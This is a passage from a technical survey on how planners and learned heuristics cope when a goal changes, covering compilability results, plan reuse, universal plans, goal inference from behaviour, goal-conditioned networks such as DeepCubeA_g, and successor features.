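With unlimited memory, a planner could store whether a plan exists for every combination of start and goal. For $n$ two-valued facts, this table has $2^n \times 3^n = 6^n$ entries, or about 3.7 quadrillion for twenty facts. It is harder to determine whether a much smaller data structure could give the same answers.

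Theorists call this the question of compilability. They divide a problem into a fixed part, which the program receives early, and a varying part, which it receives later. The program can spend unlimited time processing the fixed part, but it can keep only a data structure of polynomial size. The problem is compilable if the program can then solve it in polynomial time for every varying part. In planning, the facts and actions are the natural fixed part, and the start and goal are the varying part.

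Liberatore proved in *On the Compilability of Diagnosis, Planning, Reasoning about Actions, Belief Revision, etc* (1998) that planning is not compilable in this sense unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP, and it collapses if all the classes above a certain level are the same. Most theorists think it does not collapse. Liberatore restated the result in *The Complexity of Modified Instances* (2004) for a restricted form of STRIPS in which actions only make facts true. This form resembles the delete relaxation, in which it is easy to find a plan, but its actions can also require a fact to be false, so making one fact true can permanently block another action.

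A domain from Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, helps to explain why preparation fails. It turns planning into a standard NP-complete problem, in which a program has to choose true or false for each of $n$ variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause has three parts, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is true, or $z$ is false", and at least one part must hold. Jonsson and Bäckström put the list of clauses into the initial state, but it can also go into the goal:

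1. Give each variable two actions, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. Both require that the variable has no value yet, and no action can undo the choice.
2. For each of the $8n^3$ possible clauses, add a fact that says the clause is satisfied, and actions that make this fact true once one of the clause's three parts holds.
3. Start with no variable set and no clause satisfied. The goal is that every clause on the list is satisfied.

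A plan exists exactly when some assignment of values to the variables satisfies all the clauses. The actions and the initial state are the same for every list of clauses over $n$ variables, so only the goal changes. With ten variables there are 8,000 possible clauses and therefore 2<sup>8000</sup> possible goals. A small data structure that made all the goals over $n$ variables easy would work like a cheat sheet for every logic puzzle with $n$ variables. Karp and Lipton proved in 1982 that if such sheets exist for every $n$ and grow only polynomially, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The conclusion therefore holds even if the planner knows the initial state in advance and only the goal is new.

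The difficulty extends beyond finding plans. Liberatore (1997), in *Compilability of Domain Descriptions in the Language A*, had obtained the same kind of result for programs that answer many questions about one description of actions and their effects.

Preparation does help if the goal can change only a little. In *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning*, Liberatore (2005) showed that a table of polynomial size is enough if at most a constant number of conditions in the start or goal can change. Suppose that a task has 100 two-valued facts and a fixed start. A goal can require each fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, so only 200 goals differ from the old goal in exactly one fact. Another 19,800 differ in two facts and about 1.3 million in three. A table could cover all of these, but not the roughly 18 quadrillion goals that differ in ten facts.

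To fill in the table, the planner still has to solve every one of these tasks in advance. The table therefore shortens the wait after a goal change but can greatly increase the total work. Liberatore concedes that a planner is unlikely to produce such a table by accident while solving the original task, but points out that its designers could build one deliberately if they expected the task to change.

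### Reusing the old plan

When the goal changes, a planner still has its plan for the old goal, and discarding that plan seems wasteful. If the goal in the truck task changes from "package at A" to "package at B", the first four actions are still right. The planner only has to drop the last drive and have the truck unload at B instead of A. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, investigated whether reusing an old plan is guaranteed to save work when the new goal is this similar.

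They found that it does not. If planning is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard for some class of tasks, then finding a new plan from an old one is just as hard, even if the two goals differ by only one fact. The proof is short. Suppose that a program could always adapt a plan quickly after the addition of one goal fact. Then it could solve any task from scratch:

1. Start with the empty plan, which achieves the empty goal.
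2. Add one fact from the real goal and adapt the plan.
3. Repeat until the goal is complete. If some step has no solution, the full goal has none either.

A goal with fifty facts needs only fifty adaptations, one for each fact. If each adaptation were fast, planning for the whole goal would be fast too, which can't be true because planning is hard. "Fast" here is relative to the size of the task, not counting the length of the old plan, because an exponentially long old plan would make slow adaptation look fast. The argument holds however the program adapts the plan.

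Nebel and Koehler separately studied conservative reuse, in which the new plan must keep as many of the old steps as possible. This can be harder than planning from scratch. They constructed a class of tasks for which planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative reuse is NP-complete, again with only one new goal fact. In these tasks, the old plan begins by erasing two facts for each variable of a logic puzzle, "may be true" and "may be false". To achieve the new fact, a planner needs at least one of the two facts for each variable, in a combination that solves the puzzle. A planner starting from scratch can do this easily, because it can take every step that needs these facts before erasing any of them. But a planner that must keep as many old steps as possible can drop only one of the two erasures for each variable, and choosing which one to drop requires solving the puzzle.

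Even finding the largest part of an old plan that a new plan can keep is PSPACE-hard in general. Nebel and Koehler conclude that "plan generation and plan modification cannot be separated", because a planner can't efficiently work out what to save before filling in the rest. They recommend keeping as much of the old plan as possible only where abandoning a planned step causes problems of its own, for instance because someone has already booked the truck. The systems they examined used an old plan as a hint about where to start searching and kept whatever was useful.

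Liberatore proved that such a hint can be worthless when the start changes by one fact. Suppose the truck task included a courier who would deliver the package immediately in exchange for a voucher. The old plan, made when a voucher was available, has one action. If the voucher is removed, the planner has to solve the original delivery problem, and the old plan contains no information about roads or loading. Choosing a better old plan does not always help, because Liberatore also built tasks in which the one-action plan is the only plan.

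Reuse can still save time in practice. According to *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013), experiments show that adapting a plan for a similar task is on average somewhat more efficient than planning afresh. Nebel and Koehler's own experiments had mixed results. They tested the SPA system on tasks with eight blocks, using old plans for different numbers of blocks. When the initial states were simple and similar, adapting a plan never took longer than making a new one. When some blocks were already stacked at the start, adapting could take more than five times as long. A second system, MRL, saved time on tasks with e-mail messages and mailboxes but lost time on block stacking.

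Much of the lost time went into matching, or deciding which block in the old task corresponds to which block in the new one. Matching is itself NP-hard in general. It was easier in the e-mail tasks because a message cannot be matched to a mailbox. A planner whose goal changes mid-job can often skip this step, since the objects are the same and it already has the plan to adapt.

Some cases of reuse are provably easy. de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, keep the old plan whole and allow the planner to add "glue" actions before and after it. They then look for a quantity $k$ that confines the difficulty, so that the running time is at most

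$$f(k)\cdot n^{c},$$

where $n$ is the size of the task, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow very fast. If $k$ is small, even a very large task is then manageable. The table shows which quantities have this effect.

| What is small | Does it make reuse tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of different glue actions available | Yes |
| Number of variables and values that the glue actions mention | Yes |
| Number of glue steps | No |
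| Number of glue steps and variables | No |
| Number of glue steps and values | No |
| Number of variables only | No, unless each has two values |
| Number of values only | No |

Allowing only a small number of added steps is not enough, because a planner that can choose from a thousand actions has 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences of five steps. Limiting the planner to a few different actions works better, even if it can repeat them any number of times. Each action sets its variables to fixed values, so the final state depends only on the order in which the planner last used each action. Four actions can therefore lead to at most 65 states from any given state, and ten actions to at most 9,864,101, however many other variables the task has.

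Suppose the goal in the truck task changes from "package at A" to "package at A and truck at C". The planner can keep the old plan and add two drives, and it only has to consider the four driving actions. If the new goal is "package at B", it could keep the old plan and then load at A, drive to B and unload. The resulting plan is valid but has nine actions, when five are enough.

The guarantee no longer holds if the planner can insert actions in the middle of the old plan. Even with only one kind of added action, the planner has to decide where to insert it, and each insertion can change the effect of all the steps that follow. De Haan and colleagues also point out that real planners usually allow every action as glue, and there are often very many actions. A planner therefore needs a good way to estimate which actions will matter for the new goal, and heuristics provide this kind of information.

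### Storing an action for every state

A planner could store what to do in every state instead of keeping one plan. Schoppers proposed this in 1987 under the name "universal plan", mainly for robots in unpredictable surroundings. A universal plan covers every state, but only for a single goal.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued in 1989 that most universal plans are too large to store. Suppose that a robot has $n$ two-valued sensors and $a$ switches that turn actions on or off. There are $2^n$ situations and $2^a$ possible responses to each, which gives

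$$\left(2^{a}\right)^{2^{n}}$$

different universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of electronic circuits that have $g$ gates, which is at most

$$16^{g}\,(g+n)^{2g+a}.$$

Each gate is one of sixteen types and has two inputs. Each input and each switch is connected to a gate or a sensor. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than universal plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. For a robot with one switch, the number of circuits equals the number of plans at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, and at about 15 billion gates with 40. Each additional sensor nearly doubles the number of gates a typical universal plan needs.

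The argument concerns typical functions, however, and a useful plan may be far from typical. To show that the problem was real, Ginsberg gave the example of a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied with a program called Blockhead that solves this problem efficiently. Chapman agreed that planning and universal plans are intractable, but blamed the way both represent the world.

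Ginsberg describes an earlier solution by Nilsson that used one sensor to detect how much of "fruitcake" the robot had already built, and another to detect which block it had to move first to clear a given block. These sensors make the universal plan short, but the first would have to be changed to spell a different word, even if the rules for choosing actions stayed the same. A compact universal plan can therefore look independent of its goal because the part that depends on the goal is in the robot's sensors.

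Jonsson and Bäckström replaced the counting argument with a theorem in 1996. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, not every task has a universal plan that takes up polynomial space, chooses each action in polynomial time, and reaches the goal from every state from which this is possible. Their proof uses the logic-puzzle domain with one fixed goal, that all $8n^3$ clauses are satisfied. They pose a particular puzzle by marking all the clauses that are not part of it as already satisfied in the initial state. A small, fast universal plan for this goal would solve every puzzle with $n$ variables in at most $8n^3 + 2n$ steps.

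The theorem fixes the goal and varies the state, so it does not directly cover a change of goal. But a stored policy that takes the goal as an input has to work for that fixed goal as well as others, so in general it can't be easier to build than a policy for one goal.

The requirements are easy to meet if either the space limit or the time limit is dropped. A complete table gives the next action quickly but takes exponential space. A planner that computes a shortest plan at every state and returns only its first action needs little space but can take exponential time. In this case, the compact solution separates more cleanly from its goal, because the planner accepts any goal and the table works for only one. However, the planner has to compute a new plan at every step.

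Adding randomness helps in some cases. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström found a restricted class of tasks, still PSPACE-complete, for which small randomised universal plans exist. These plans choose each action quickly but can still take many actions to reach the goal. They also compared a randomised planner with Graphplan, and neither was consistently faster.

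### Moving the goal into the actions

The results so far assume that everyone agrees which part of a task is the goal. PDDL gives the goal its own field, but the same task can be written in other ways, some of which put the goal elsewhere.

Liberatore uses one of these in a proof, adding a new fact $g$ and a new action $o$ to any task. The preconditions of $o$ are the old goal, and its only effect is to make $g$ true. The new goal is $g$. In the truck task, $g$ could be "job finished" and $o$ could be an action "finish" that requires the package to be at A. Adding "finish" to the end of any old plan gives a plan for the new task, so the two versions have essentially the same solutions.

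The goal field now contains "job finished" whatever the customer wants. To have the package delivered to B instead, a user has to change an action's precondition rather than the goal field. Liberatore moved the goal into the actions to show that knowing the goal in advance doesn't help a planner in the worst case. Since any goal can be moved this way, preparing for one set of actions and one goal is no easier than preparing for the actions alone.

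This rewriting changes the interface but hardly affects the computation. The additive heuristic's estimates for the two deliveries stay the same, and only its estimate for "job finished" depends on which delivery the customer wants. A pattern database for the old destination goes out of date in either version. The effort of changing the goal is therefore a better measure of separation than where the goal appears in the file, as long as the planner can recognise that only one action has changed. A planner that discards all its preparation whenever any action changes would lose the heuristic's estimates as well.

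A more extensive rewriting makes this problem worse. *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) changes the actions so that a planner can commit to a goal fact. Each action that achieves a goal fact gets an additional version that also marks the fact as permanent. Once a fact is marked, any action that would make it false is unavailable. The new goal is that the planner has committed to every goal fact that did not hold at the start.

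Pozanco and colleagues illustrate this with two goal facts, $x$ and $y$. One action makes $x$ true. The other requires $x$, makes it false and makes $y$ true. The shortest plan performs the first action, then the second, then the first again. In the rewritten task, the planner starts with the ordinary version of the first action, because committing to $x$ would block the second action, and commits to $x$ only at the end. They proved that every plan for either task has a counterpart in the other with the same cost.

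When the goal in the truck task is "package at A", the rewriting adds a second version of unloading at A and prevents the truck from loading the package there after a commitment. When the goal is "package at B", it changes the actions at B instead. A planner derives some information from the actions, such as the abstract state space of a pattern database. This information didn't depend on the goal in the original task, but after the rewriting it partly does.

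The rewriting had a modest effect on performance across 1,767 benchmark tasks. LAMA's first search solved 1,637 of the original tasks and 1,598 of the rewritten ones, while a planner using LM-cut solved 917 and 887. In a domain based on Tetris, LAMA solved 17 tasks before the rewriting and 10 after it, so Pozanco and colleagues' description of "no additional overhead" is too generous for some domains. In block stacking, LAMA solved all 35 tasks in both forms, but found plans with a much lower total action cost for the rewritten ones. How a task represents its goal can therefore affect a planner's performance, even when the possible plans are equivalent.

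The boundary between domain and problem can move too. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) presents a single domain that can represent every propositional planning task, meaning any task whose facts and actions are listed individually. Its only action, "apply", takes the name of another action as its argument, and the initial state contains that action's preconditions and effects as facts. Written this way, the truck task has 17 objects, one for each of its ten actions and seven facts. Its initial state contains 36 facts that describe the actions and two that give the locations of the truck and the package.

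In this version, the domain file contains no information about trucks or roads, so a planner that prepared only from it could learn nothing specific to deliveries. The same planner would learn a great deal from the ordinary domain file for the same task. Haslum and Corrêa conclude that for some PDDL domains, no specialised strategy is more efficient than a planner that works for every domain.

Their construction can make the description exponentially larger. Ordinary PDDL describes actions with placeholders, such as "drive from any location to any neighbouring one", and the translation has to list every individual case first. Haslum and Corrêa also argue that no universal domain can avoid this growth for all PDDL tasks. A fixed domain limits how many things each fact can relate. For a given number of objects, this limits the number of facts and therefore the length of the shortest plans.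 Some short PDDL descriptions need plans so long that a fixed domain would need an exponential number of objects to allow them.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An observer who sees only what an agent does has even less to go on than someone who reads a task file. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether such an observer can work out what a person wants. They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$:

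$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows the policy completely, any reward function is compatible with it. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The observer can therefore explain the same behaviour in very different ways. A truck that fetches the package from C and delivers it to A could be following:

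- a competent planner with the goal "package at A";
- a fixed script, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that looks only one action ahead, with a reward of 1 for exactly the actions that the truck takes;
- a planner that minimises reward, with a reward function that penalises exactly those actions.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and they argue that this does not favour the reasonable explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the last three need little more than that. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases contains more, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's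 length, but an assistant that acted on the reversed reward would work against the person. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument assumes a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Someone who can open the program and change it can still tell some explanations apart. If they replace A with B in a planner's goal field, they get a different plan, while a fixed script continues to deliver to A. This test can distinguish a planner from a script, although Liberatore's rewriting shows that the place to change the goal may be in the actions instead of the goal field. A trained network has no labelled fields, so finding where to make the change is itself a problem.

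### What remains possible in structured domains

The impossibility theorems cover all possible sets of actions, including those designed to encode logic puzzles. Particular domains can be much easier. In block stacking, a planner can find some plan in polynomial time, for example by putting every block on the table before building the new stacks, so it can switch goals quickly without preparation. But Selman proved in 1994 that for some block-stacking goals, no small and fast universal plan always produces a shortest plan unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The effort of changing a goal can therefore depend on how short the new plan has to be.

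Jonsson and Bäckström showed that small and fast universal plans exist wherever a planner can find shortest plans in polynomial time. The universal plan is then the planner itself, which runs again at every state and accepts any goal. They left open whether the same is true of domains where finding a plan is easy but finding a shortest one is hard. Haslum and Corrêa take this work to suggest that one general strategy can solve every task in a domain only if the domain's tasks are tractable, and they expect such domains to be difficult to recognise from the form of their PDDL descriptions.

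Large savings are possible even in hard domains. The theorems classify methods by how their running time grows with the size of the task, so a method that replanned a thousand times faster after every goal change would not contradict them. They also cover only methods that succeed on every solvable task, but a planner can be useful even if it fails on some. They do not apply to a puzzle of one fixed size, such as Rubik's Cube, where relabelling the pieces lets Korf's tables be used for any fully specified target.

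## Learned heuristics and value functions under a new goal

The planners described so far compute their heuristics from a description of the task. A program can also learn a heuristic from examples, and training then replaces the backward search that fills a pattern database. Geffner wrote in 2018 that a learner can easily infer a heuristic for all the states of one problem, but not one that is valid for every problem, because it can handle new problems only if it has experience of related ones. How much training a new goal requires therefore depends on whether the learned function takes the goal as an input and on which goals the training covered.

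### One goal built into the training

DeepCubeA, a program from 2019, learns a heuristic for the Rubik's Cube without any human knowledge of how to solve it. Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, describe a neural network that takes a cube state and estimates how many quarter turns it is from the solved cube. Training repeats these steps:

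1. Start from the solved cube and make between 1 and 30 random moves.
2. Apply each of the 12 possible moves to the resulting state, and use an older copy of the network to estimate the distance from each successor. The solved cube always gets 0.
3. Add 1 to the lowest of these estimates, and adjust the network so that its estimate for the state moves toward the result.
4. Replace the older copy with the current network whenever the error is small enough.

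The goal determines where the scrambles start and which state is given the value 0. Accurate values then spread outward from the solved cube, much as they do in the backward search that builds a pattern database, and the network learned the states near the goal first. Training used 10 billion examples and took 36 hours on two graphics processors, with six more generating data. With a weighted form of A\*, the program solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. Most of the other solutions were two moves longer than the shortest.

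Learning saves memory but makes changing the goal slower. The network takes up 0.06 GB, while the optimal solver's tables in the same tests take up 182 GB. But a new goal requires training a new network, which takes longer than building Korf's tables. Those tables took about an hour to build in 1997, though they guide the search less well.

On the Rubik's Cube, the relabelling that lets Korf's tables be used for any fully specified target also works for DeepCubeA's network. It does not work for a partial goal, such as a cross on every face.

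Later work made training for a single goal more efficient. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to predict the last move of a random scramble, and solved cubes by undoing the predicted moves one by one. This method gave a better balance of solution length and computation than DeepCubeA, with much less training data. Every scramble starts from the solved cube, so every training label still depends on that goal.

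Anything that stays constant during training gets built into the network in the same way, including the actions. Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli (2024), in *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems*, point out that DeepCubeA needs retraining from scratch after even a slight change to the possible moves. They trained a network on versions of the 15-Puzzle in which each square allowed a different random set of moves, some of them diagonal. On unseen versions, the network's estimates accounted for 98% of the variation in true distances when it received the available moves as an input, and 46% when it didn't. The target arrangement stayed the same throughout, so this network can handle new actions but not a new goal.

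### Adding the goal to the input

DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub>, from Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal's *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, takes the goal as an input and otherwise keeps DeepCubeA's architecture almost unchanged. For the cube, the goal is a list of 54 stickers, each with one of the six colours or a seventh value for "unspecified". To generate a training goal, the program starts from a random state, takes up to 30 random moves, lists the facts that hold in the final state, and deletes a random selection of them. The remaining facts form a goal that the final state satisfies, and training adjusts the estimate for the starting state as before.

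Agostinelli and colleagues could not include DeepCubeA in the test on random goals because it would have needed more than a day of training for each of the 500 goals. The table compares DeepCubeA with DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> on the standard goals, and DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> with Fast Downward on the random ones. Fast Downward's figure is for the best of three heuristics, and every program had 200 seconds per problem.

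| Puzzle | Standard goal: shortest solutions, DeepCubeA | Standard goal: shortest solutions, DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> | Random goals: solved by DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> | Random goals: solved by Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 60.3% | 35.0% | 99.4% | 33.8% |
| 15-Puzzle | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24-Puzzle | 97.0% | 55.2% | 99.6% | 26.0% |

Both learned programs solved every problem with a standard goal. Compared with the other program, DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub>, which accepts any goal, found solutions that were on average 2.5% longer on the cube, 1.1% longer on the 24-Puzzle, and the same length on the 15-Puzzle. It also used twice as many training examples for the cube, 20 billion instead of 10 billion. The longer solutions may be partly due to the search rather than the network, since DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> generated about a third as many nodes on the cube and a nineteenth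 as many on the 24-Puzzle.

The random goals make the program's results look a little better than they should. Deleting facts at random leaves anything from a complete state to an empty goal, and the average solution on the cube had 15 moves, compared with 22 for the solved cube. Fast Downward was also at a disadvantage because it had no training and no graphics processors. Even so, the program replaced more than 500 days of retraining with searches of about half a minute each.

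Agostinelli and colleagues then tried goals that people might want, such as a cross on all six faces. A user writes a few logical rules that define the pattern, a separate solver finds a set of stickers that fits the rules, and the network guides a search for that set. For the six crosses, the rules took 0.4 seconds to process and the search took 2 seconds. The average solution had 13 moves, while reaching the solved cube, which also has a cross on every face, took 24. The network was therefore estimating the distance to the nearest suitable state rather than to one typical example.

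Other patterns took longer. To put a cup shape on four faces, the program tried an average of 42.5 sets of stickers and searched for more than six minutes, possibly because many of the sets described cubes that cannot occur. In Sokoban, it failed to push the boxes into a square from 12% of the starting positions, some of which did not have enough room for the square. A later algorithm in Agostinelli (2025), *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure*, handles goals specified by what must not be true and uses the conflicts it finds to refine its next attempt.

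None of these patterns appeared in training as a pattern, but the network receives each one, such as the cross, as a partial list of stickers, the same kind of input it was trained on. A condition on the route, such as never turning the left face, can't be expressed as a list of stickers, so the network has no input for it.

By 2026, the goal had become a standard input. Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, gives the training target for a state $s$ and a goal $g$, which is a set of states:

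$$h'(s,g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ \min\limits_a \big[\,c(s,a) + h(T(s,a),\,g)\,\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $c(s,a)$ is its cost. Neither depends on the goal, so a program can use the same recorded actions to train for many goals. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this fact. If the truck in the truck task is supposed to deliver the package to A but unloads it at B, the program can store the failed attempt as an example of how to achieve "package at B". DeepXube does the same with failed searches by turning one of the deepest states they reached into a goal.

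Liberatore's compilability theorem also covers trained networks of moderate size, because they are trained before the goal is known. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no amount of training can make such a network give the right action quickly for every goal in every domain. This limit does not apply to DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> because its puzzles have a fixed size, and it can also fall back on search when its estimates are wrong.

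### Goals with any number of objects

A list of 54 stickers has a fixed length that suits one puzzle, but in a delivery domain the number of packages and the number of facts in the goal vary from task to task. Graph neural networks can handle this variation because they apply the same update rule to any number of objects. They compute a list of numbers for each object and repeatedly update it using the objects that appear with it in some fact.

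Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, add the goal to the network's input as a special kind of fact. In the truck task, the input would contain "package at C" as an ordinary fact and "package at A" as a goal fact. A user can change the destination by replacing the goal fact, without changing the network's weights. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) uses the same method in three different architectures, so this has become a common way to supply the goal.

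The goals used in training matter as much as the input format. Ståhlberg and Geffner compared three ways of relabelling failed attempts. Suppose the original goal is "package 1 at A and package 2 at B", and the truck has delivered package 1 to A and left package 2 at C:

- Relabelling with the full state gives a goal that fixes the position of everything, including the truck.
- Relabelling with part of the original goal gives "package 1 at A".
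- Relabelling with the same structure but other objects can give "package 1 at A and package 2 at C".

Relabelling with part of the original goal or with its structure was particularly effective, and networks trained in these ways learned general policies on large tasks. The methods differed only in their relabelling, which suggests that training on complete states prepares a network poorly for goals that leave most facts unspecified, even though it can take both kinds of goal in the same input format. The better methods also produce a curriculum automatically, because early attempts achieve small parts of the goal and later ones achieve larger parts.

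In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), best-first search generates the experience instead. The cycle starts with a heuristic that gives no guidance, solves small tasks by search, learns from the states that mattered, and uses the improved heuristic on larger tasks. The starting states, goals and number of objects vary during training. Other networks also seem to generalise fairly easily to more goals of a familiar kind. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Sokoban agent trained with four boxes and four targets can also solve levels with more of each.

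Simpler models can do well without a neural network. *Return to Tradition* (2024) turns a task into a graph whose nodes are the objects, the current facts and the goal facts, and then extracts features with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Give each node a colour according to its type, such as "object" or "goal fact about a package".
2. Give each node a new colour that depends on its old colour and the colours of its neighbours.
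3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Count how often each colour has occurred, and use the counts as the input to a simple model, such as a weighted sum.

At the start of the truck task, the goals "package at A" and "package at B" give the same counts in step 1. After one round of step 2, the counts differ because A is next to the fact about the truck's position and has one road, while B has two roads and no truck. For a new goal, the program has to recount the colours, which is quick, but it can keep the weights.

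This method can fail without warning on an unfamiliar kind of goal, because it ignores colours that did not occur in training. If every training goal was about packages, a goal fact such as "truck at C" gets a colour with no weight. The heuristic then returns roughly the value it would for a task with nothing left to achieve, and does not guide the search toward C.

A low training error does not rule out such failures. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) reports more than a million planning runs with different settings and finds no strong correlation between measures of training success and planning performance. The best settings produced small, fast models rather than the models that could distinguish the most graphs. This fits the earlier results for evolved heuristics, where fast evaluation of states made up for much of the programs' inaccuracy.

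Language models can also write a heuristic for one domain as ordinary code. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used such code to make weak planners competitive with strong ones, according to Gestrin and Seipp, whose own evolved programs work for any domain. A language model wrote several Python heuristics for each domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on training tasks. The code reads the goal at run time, so it works for any kind of goal it was written to handle. A function that adds up undelivered packages' distances from their destinations would work for any list of destinations, but it would return 0 for "truck at C", as the Weisfeiler-Leman model does. A person can read this function, unlike the model, and notice that it ignores the truck's location.

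### Heuristics that have to work in new domains

An unfamiliar domain is a harder test than an unfamiliar goal, because the actions change as well. *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics* (Gomoluch, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt that used 3,956 states from solved problems in three domains. One set of models received only simple features, such as the number of variables and the number of goal facts not yet achieved. On delivery problems, these models behaved almost exactly like the heuristic that counts unachieved goal facts. Other models received the FF heuristic's value and details of its relaxed plan, and did much better overall. In both cases the features depend on the goal, but the learned weights do not. Computing the features for the better models requires running FF's computation again at every state.

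Later programs take the whole domain description as an input. Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan's GOOSE trains one heuristic on many domains and then uses it on others. *GADAR* (2026) similarly trains a policy that ranks the available actions. When tested on each of eight domains after training on the other seven, the policy solved only 4% to 29% of the tasks in the harder domains. The per-domain results suggest one reason. In the Logistics domain, truck and aeroplane actions have the same structure, but trucks drive within a city and aeroplanes fly between cities. A network that ignores action names may not be able to tell these actions apart.

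*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) tested a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that had learned to write plans for several domains. The model produced no valid plans on 500 tasks from two new domains, one of which, Briefcase, is much like the example in the PDDL manual. It wrote correct syntax, gave the actions suitable arguments and seldom violated a precondition, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Its knowledge of how actions work carried over to the new domains better than its ability to choose useful ones. This is only suggestive, since the test covered a single small model and two domains, but the same pattern appears in planners, whose successor function, unlike their guidance, works for any goal.

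### Successor features

Reinforcement learning usually specifies an agent's task with a reward function instead of a goal. The agent learns a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A new reward function makes the old values wrong, just as a new goal makes a pattern database wrong.

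Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, split the value into a part that depends on the reward and a part that does not. Suppose that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of some measurable features $\phi$, with weights $w$:

$$r_t = \phi_t \cdot w.$$

The weights are constant, so they can come out of the sum over time:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, \phi_t\cdot w\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi_t\Big]}_{\psi^\pi(s,a)}\cdot\; w.$$

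The agent learns $\psi^\pi$, the expected total of each feature if it keeps following policy $\pi$. When the reward changes, it multiplies $\psi^\pi$ by the new weights and immediately has the correct values of $\pi$ under the new reward. These are not the values of the best policy for that reward.

In the truck task, let the features record the moments at which the package arrives at A, the package arrives at B, and the truck arrives at C. An agent with the policy for "package at A" starts from the initial state, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It delivers on the sixth action and reaches C on the second, so its successor features are

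$$\psi = (0.9^5,\; 0,\; 0.9) \approx (0.59,\; 0,\; 0.9).$$

For "truck at C" the weights are $(0,0,1)$ and the value is 0.9, which is the best possible, because the old policy happens to go to C by the shortest route. For "package at B" the weights are $(0,1,0)$ and the value is 0. This is correct for the old policy, which never unloads at B, but an agent that unloaded the package there would get $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

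The agent can improve on the old policy by choosing the action with the highest value at each step. When the truck is at B with the package on board, unloading has a value of 1 and driving on has a value of 0, so the agent unloads. Earlier in the trip, every action has a value of 0, so the agent has no reason to drive to C rather than back to A. The new weights correct a decision when one departure from the old policy is enough, but they do not produce a new plan.

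Storing several policies helps. Given $\psi^{\pi_1}, \psi^{\pi_2}, \dots$, the agent picks the action

$$\arg\max_a\, \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w,$$

and Barreto and colleagues proved that the result is at least as good as every stored policy. If each stored policy is the best one for its own weights $w_i$, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_i \lVert w - w_i\rVert$$

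compared with the best policy for the new weights, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the feature vector can have. The guarantee is useful when the new reward is close to an old one. Between the two deliveries, the bound comes to about 28, but the better delivery is only worth 0.66, so it guarantees nothing.

Under a conjunctive goal such as "package at B and truck at C", the agent should be rewarded only when both facts hold, and no weighted sum of separate features for the two facts can represent that reward. The agent needs an extra feature for each combination, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of goals.

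### Preparing for every reward at once

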